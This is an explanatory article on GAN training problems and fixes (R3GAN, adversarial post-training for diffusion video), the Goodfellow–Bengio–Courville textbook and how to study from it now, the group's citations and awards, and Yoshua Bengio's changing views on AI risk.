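Training an ordinary network means reducing a single error function, but in a GAN, a step that helps one network can undo the other's progress. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* illustrates this with a game in which one player controls x and tries to lower V = xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. With infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at x = y = 0 forever, at a constant distance. With finite steps, they move away from it. At a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step. In a real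 GAN, this shows up as a generator that moves from one kind of image to another without settling.

Mode collapse occurs when the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Complete collapse is rare, according to the tutorial, but partial collapse is common, with samples that share colours and textures or show the same dog from several angles. Mode collapse can be hard to spot because each image may look good on its own. One explanation is the order of optimization. If the generator could fully optimize against a fixed discriminator, it would do best to turn every z into the one image the discriminator rates highest. The discriminator would then learn to reject that image, and the generator would move on to another. The 2014 paper warned against training the generator too far without updating the discriminator.

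Researchers first tried several separate fixes. Minibatch features let the discriminator compare each image with others in its batch, so it can detect samples that are too similar. Unrolling computes the generator's gradient through several future updates of the discriminator, so the generator gains less by collapsing onto one image. Label smoothing sets the discriminator's target for real images at 0.9 instead of 1, to prevent extremely confident predictions. Training with class labels nearly always made the images look better, though Goodfellow could not say why.

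Averaging the generator's weights over recent training steps is now standard. Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) explain in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* that this narrows the circles around the equilibrium but does not remove them. They added a penalty that pulls the generator's images towards those of its own average, and proved that this turns the circles into an inward spiral in a one-dimensional toy GAN. On photographs of faces, the penalty improved one established GAN's Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 3.90 to 3.15. FID compares the features that a recognition network computes for real and generated images, and lower is better. A Transformer-based GAN got slightly worse, from 2.17 to 2.27.

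### R3GAN: separating the two problems

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) treated instability and mode collapse as separate problems with separate solutions in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*. They traced collapse to the way the classic loss evaluates real and generated images separately. If a single boundary divides all the real images from the fakes, the generator can lower its loss by moving every fake just across the nearest part of that boundary. Their model, R3GAN, uses a paired loss from earlier work by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, which depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a generated image and a real one. Each real image then serves as a separate reference point, so the generator can't leave out whole regions of the data.

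To stabilize training, Huang and colleagues added two penalties on the discriminator's gradient, which measures how sharply its score changes when the pixels change. R1 applies to real images and R2 to generated ones. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat, because any remaining slope would push the generator away from the solution. They proved that training with the paired loss and either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

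They tested the combinations on images made of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations, or modes:

| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | R1 only | training diverged |
| Paired | R1 only | training diverged |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

The result is clear, though the networks were small. The second penalty made training stable with either loss, and pairing then recovered the missing modes. The convergence proof guarantees little, since the paired loss with R1 alone meets the proof's conditions on the penalty but still diverged. Training starts far from the solution, where a penalty on real images does little to control how the discriminator behaves on fakes.

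### From DCGAN to diffusion models

GANs became popular with DCGAN, which Alec Radford and colleagues released in November 2015. Earlier systems had reached high resolution only by adding detail in stages, while DCGAN produced the whole image at once. It used convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, and batch normalization, which keeps the values inside the network in a steady range. Its random input vectors also had some structure. Subtracting the vector for a man without glasses from the vector for a man with glasses, then adding the vector for a woman, produced a woman with glasses.

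In 2019, Tero Karras and colleagues introduced StyleGAN, which first converts the random vector into a "style" that adjusts the generator's layers. That year, Philip Wang used it to make *This Person Does Not Exist*, a work that shows realistic faces of invented people. The same capability makes deepfakes possible, which are convincing fake images or videos of real people. Huang and colleagues warn that deepfakes can cause personal harm and that invented influencers can spread disinformation.

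By then GANs had accumulated many tricks. When Huang and colleagues removed these from StyleGAN2, the FID for faces rose from 7.5 to 12.5, and the remaining network resembled DCGAN. With their new loss and more modern layers, the FID fell to 7.0 for the same amount of training. They argue that fear of instability had kept developers from updating GAN architectures, while diffusion models adopted attention and other advances.

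Diffusion models avoid the contest between networks by training a single network to remove noise from real images, so the right answer is always available. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. On varied photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, their model had an FID of 2.91, against 4.06 for BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, according to figures that Huang and colleagues collected. Their model needed 250 network passes per image, while the GAN needed one. Goodfellow attributes the decline of GANs to the added complexity of a second network in the training loop, which later methods don't need and which his labmates had objected to at the party.

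GANs did not necessarily produce worse images than diffusion models. R3GAN later reached an FID of 2.09 (lower is better) on the same kind of photographs in one pass, compared with 2.23 for a strong diffusion model that took 79 passes. But R3GAN covered slightly less of the variety in the data than many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues also did not test it on large images or text prompts, where diffusion models are most widely used.

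### Adversarial training inside diffusion models

Adversarial training is still in use because diffusion models need many passes to generate an output. A few seconds of high-resolution video can take several minutes to generate, even on a top GPU. Distillation, which trains a faster model to reproduce the output of a slower one, reduces the number of passes but tends to produce blurry images when only one or a few remain. Adversarial training penalizes this blur because the discriminator can use it to distinguish generated images from real ones, which are sharp.

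In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025), Lin, Xia and colleagues at ByteDance first distilled a diffusion model with 8 billion weights into a one-step model, but its output was very blurry. They then trained the one-step model as the generator of a GAN, with a copy of the original diffusion model as the discriminator and real images and videos as the data. The resulting model can generate two seconds of video at 1280 by 720 pixels in one step.

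Training it ran into the old problems at a much larger scale. Lin and colleagues distilled the diffusion model first because starting directly from it led to collapse. The R1 penalty was also essential, but the software for training large Transformers could not compute the second derivatives it needs. They approximated the penalty by adding slight noise to a real sample and penalizing any change in the discriminator's score. Without this penalty, the discriminator's loss soon fell to zero and the generator produced plain coloured panels.

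Human raters compared the one-step videos with the original model's 25-step versions. More raters preferred the one-step videos for visual fidelity, by 10.4 percentage points, but more preferred the originals for structural integrity, such as correctly formed bodies and objects, by 38.5 points. Adversarial training therefore restored detail but not structure. Lin and colleagues suspect that the generator lacks the capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of image in a single pass.

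A less extreme version keeps more steps. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes fast video models that its developers distilled to 16 network passes and then trained against a discriminator to restore lost visual quality. They added random noise to images before passing them to the discriminator, which kept training stable without the R1 penalty.

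## The Deep Learning textbook, and how the group's work spread

Goodfellow was already writing a textbook with Bengio and Courville when he broke off to build the first GAN. They finished it in April 2016 after two and a half years, according to KDnuggets' *New Deep Learning Book Finished, Finalized Online Version Available*, and MIT Press published the printed edition later that year. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) also keep the complete text of *Deep Learning* online for free, as web pages because their contract forbids electronic formats that are too easy to copy. They have made only small corrections since it went to print. In 2024 their site listed only the 2016 edition, which predates the Transformer by a year.

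### Contents and order

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville divide the book into 20 chapters. After an introduction, Part I (134 pages) covers mathematics and the basics of machine learning, Part II (314 pages) the networks that practitioners were using, and Part III (236 pages) research topics. Kim (2016), who reviewed the book for a medical informatics journal, describes the methods in Part II as "essentially solved technologies" and the ideas in Part III as more speculative.

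Goodfellow told Bauman that the authors chose this order so that readers who start at page one would meet every prerequisite before they needed it, and so that the material would run from least to most likely to go out of date. Linear algebra therefore comes near the start, and PixelCNN, a 2016 model that generates images one pixel at a time, comes near the end. The authors expected PixelCNN to be obsolete by the time the book was printed.

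Generative models come last because they need the most preparation. Goodfellow says the authors favoured the subject because all three were experts in it, and that they didn't see it as the culmination of the field. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has no chapter because none of the authors knew enough to write a good one. Many readers considered this a defect in 2016, the year AlphaGo, a DeepMind program trained partly by reinforcement learning, beat one of the world's best Go players. The gap matters more now that developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models.

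The authors guessed which parts of the book would become dated, and they were right about the mathematics but less accurate about the rest. The book covers recurrent networks in the part on established methods, but Transformers replaced them in most language work within a few years. It covers generative models in the speculative part, and Goodfellow now finds it a little surprising that almost every powerful AI system contains one.

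Attention and GANs get little space in the textbook, and neither has a heading in the table of contents. Attention comes up in a 17-page section on natural language processing, and GANs share a 19-page section with several other kinds of generator. Boltzmann machines and their relatives take up 33 pages, half of the chapter on generative models. The section called "Adversarial Training" in chapter 7 covers training a recognition network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, not GANs.

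### Studying from the book now

About half of the 710 pages of text are still worth reading closely:

| Chapters | Pages | Use now |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5: mathematics, machine learning basics | 29–160 | Still valid |
| 6–8: basic networks, regularization, optimization | 163–320 | Still valid; the core of the book |
| 9: convolutional networks | 321–362 | Still useful for images |
| 10: recurrent networks | 363–408 | Mostly history, but explains gates |
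| 11: practical methodology | 409–430 | Still valid |
| 12: applications | 431–474 | Out of date |
| 13–19: research topics | 479–644 | Read selected sections |
| 20: generative models | 645–710 | Mostly history |

The authors wrote partly for software engineers with no background in machine learning or statistics, but the pace suits readers who have already taken courses in calculus and linear algebra. The linear algebra chapter is only 22 pages and, as Kim notes, leaves out many important topics, so it works better as a refresher than as a first course.

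Chapter 6 is worth reading slowly. It begins with a tiny network that learns XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No linear model can compute XOR, so the example shows why a network needs curved or kinked functions between its layers. The chapter later covers backpropagation in twenty pages. The book has no exercises and no code for the major software libraries, so readers have to supply their own practice, and the XOR network makes a good first program.

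Chapter 7 is about regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The methods still work, but they matter less for language models that are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Chapter 8 covers Adam, which adjusts the size of the training step separately for each weight and is still a default choice. Chapter 11 has dated least of the practical chapters because its advice applies to any kind of network. It explains how to choose a measure of success, start from a simple baseline, decide whether to collect more data, and find bugs.

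The four pages on the LSTM and other gated networks in Chapter 10 are worth a quick read because the linear layers in current hybrid models also use gates. In Part III, the sections on denoising autoencoders (from page 501) and denoising score matching (page 611) are still relevant. Score matching trains a network to estimate how an image should change to become more probable, and diffusion models do much the same at many levels of noise.

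Readers of the textbook can leave most of chapter 20, which is about Boltzmann machines and related models, for later. The outline of Beigy's December lecture in *Deep Generative Models* at Sharif University of Technology (Beigy, 2024) has headings for GANs and four other families of models but none for Boltzmann machines.

Transformers are the first topic to add from newer texts, and the free online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* teaches them with working code. It also covers large-scale pretraining, in which a developer trains one network on an enormous body of text before adapting it to particular tasks. The section on "pretraining" in *Deep Learning* describes a different technique, which prepares a network one layer at a time and has largely gone out of use.

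For readers interested in image generators, David Foster's practical book *Generative Deep Learning* (O'Reilly) shows how to build GANs and Transformers. The opening chapter of its later edition, "Generative Modeling", introduces six families of generative models, including diffusion. Readers need a separate book for reinforcement learning, such as the standard text by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto.

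### Reviews and readers

The first reviewers were enthusiastic. insideHPC's *Book Review* (2016) predicted that the book would become the "AI-bible" and said every data scientist should read it. KDnuggets also expected it to become the standard work, but warned that it was not for people with only a passing interest. Kim's review mostly summarizes the book chapter by chapter and closes with a passage on medical imaging. All three reviews appeared within months of the book's completion, so they are evidence that it was warmly received, but they can't show whether it stayed in use.

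Evidence of later readers is scattered. *Deep Generative Models* (Otsuka, 2016) is a presentation of chapter 20 given to a reading group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in August 2016. Almost ten years later, Ma (2026) published notes on the same chapter, titled *Goodfellow Deep Learning — Chapter 20*. One set of lecture slides that covers material up to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, refers students to chapter 10 for teacher forcing, which means training a network on the correct previous words instead of its own output. These examples show that people still study from the book, but not how many courses assign it.

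### Citations

The GAN paper is by far the most cited of the three works. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 85,000 citations in late 2024. By November 2025 the paper had more than 105,000 on Google Scholar, according to Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*. Bengio had just become the first living scientist with over a million Google Scholar citations, according to Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025).

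Other databases count far fewer citations, partly because Google Scholar includes books and preprints from anywhere on the internet. An undated listing, AnswerThis' *Yoshua Bengio*, gives the GAN paper 21,715 citations and the attention paper 14,564. Its details are unreliable. It places Bengio at a university centre in Algeria, apparently because the town there is also called Mila. Its top entry, with 75,636 citations, is "Deep learning", a 2015 review article that Bengio wrote with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. The textbook has the same title, so any citation count for it is easy to get wrong.

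In the same listing, the group's earlier encoder–decoder paper has 23,197 citations, well above the attention paper's count. Attention improved translation far more, but the earlier paper also introduced a gated unit that became popular in recurrent networks, which probably explains much of its count. Researchers have many reasons to cite a paper that introduced a widely used component or serves as a standard point of comparison.

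Comparisons across fields are even less informative. Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) compared the GAN paper's 105,000 citations with 11,000 for Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity. The difference reflects the size and publishing habits of machine learning more than the relative importance of the ideas. Well-cited papers can also be forgotten quickly. Goodfellow's earlier paper on Maxout, a type of network layer, was the most cited paper from a leading 2013 conference, but people who hear him mention it now ask what Maxout is. He had expected GANs to be popular for only a year and was surprised that they stayed popular for at least five.

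Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, told Nature that raw counts are "crude metrics" that some researchers manipulate. Bengio says he pays as little attention as possible to his own counts, and he does not rank his work by them. In a Nature interview excerpted in Briefly's *It keeps me awake at night*, he acknowledged the attention work behind the Transformer. He also mentioned curriculum learning, which means presenting training data in a particular order instead of at random, and which he thought got far less notice than it deserved.

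### Awards

Test of Time awards go to papers that a conference published ten years earlier. In 2024, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) made an exception and gave two awards instead of one, to the GAN paper and to Google's paper on its single-vector translation network. David Warde-Farley gave the award talk for the GAN paper, which he co-wrote, and stressed how much the whole laboratory had contributed to it.

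The attention paper was runner-up to the paper on Adam for the main award at another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. ICLR (2025) described the attention paper as a foundation of Transformers and large language models. The single-vector network received a full award, even though the attention paper showed how to do without the single vector. This difference is weak evidence of their relative merit, because each conference chooses only among its own papers from one year.

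ICLR (2026) honoured DCGAN, by Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala, for starting the field of image generation, while noting that the field has since moved from GANs to diffusion models. None of the three belonged to the Montreal group. This may be the most informative award for GANs, because other researchers' success in getting much better images from the method is stronger evidence of its influence than a citation count.

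Citations and awards don't measure how much a work improved AI systems. Measuring that requires comparing results on the same task with and without the method, as the Montreal group did when it tested attention on English–French translation. It also requires judging how soon someone else would have found the idea, which citation counts don't reflect. The textbook is even harder to assess because it introduced no new method. It could affect AI systems only through what its readers built, and nobody has measured that.

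### Where the authors went

The group's knowledge also spread as people changed jobs. Goodfellow was a research scientist at OpenAI when the book came out and was later at Google, according to an author note on the bookselling site 49th Shelf. Razvan Pascanu, who shared the leaving party where the GAN idea came up, was moving to DeepMind. Mehdi Mirza, another co-author on the GAN paper, later co-wrote a reinforcement learning paper that won the 2026 Test of Time award from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Radford, who had built on the group's work from outside, was first author of OpenAI's first GPT paper in 2018.

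Such moves show that companies wanted people with these skills, but not what each person contributed after arriving. The biggest step from attention to current language models was the Transformer, and most of the researchers who developed it worked at Google. Bengio remained a professor in Montreal. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and became its scientific director.

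### Bengio on his own part in this

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that attention "gave rise to Transformers, which power LLMs" (large language models). He had intended the work on attention as the start of a longer programme to give neural networks deliberate, step-by-step reasoning.

Bengio writes that for most of his career he did not think about harmful uses because his results seemed so far from human abilities. He now believes he was "wrong and short-sighted". ChatGPT changed his mind within a few months of its release in November 2022. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but by the time of the essay he put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also objects to a BBC headline that described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, and says he never told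 anyone that. But in TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, from the same year, he compared the shock to believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

In *Yoshua Bengio*, a July 2024 interview for TIME, Pillay (2024) asked Bengio whether it was unethical to advance the most powerful models at a leading company. Bengio replied that safety depends on progress in machine learning, because an AI system must be very capable to understand what people want and what its actions will cause. He considered such work acceptable if safety advanced at the same pace, but thought the leading companies were not meeting this condition.

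By October 2026 his position had hardened. In an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, Bengio (2026) wrote that "my work in deep learning helped lead us to this point". He did not single out attention or GANs, or estimate how much of the progress was his. He admitted to years of motivated reasoning, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier to those who warned them. He asked researchers who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI.
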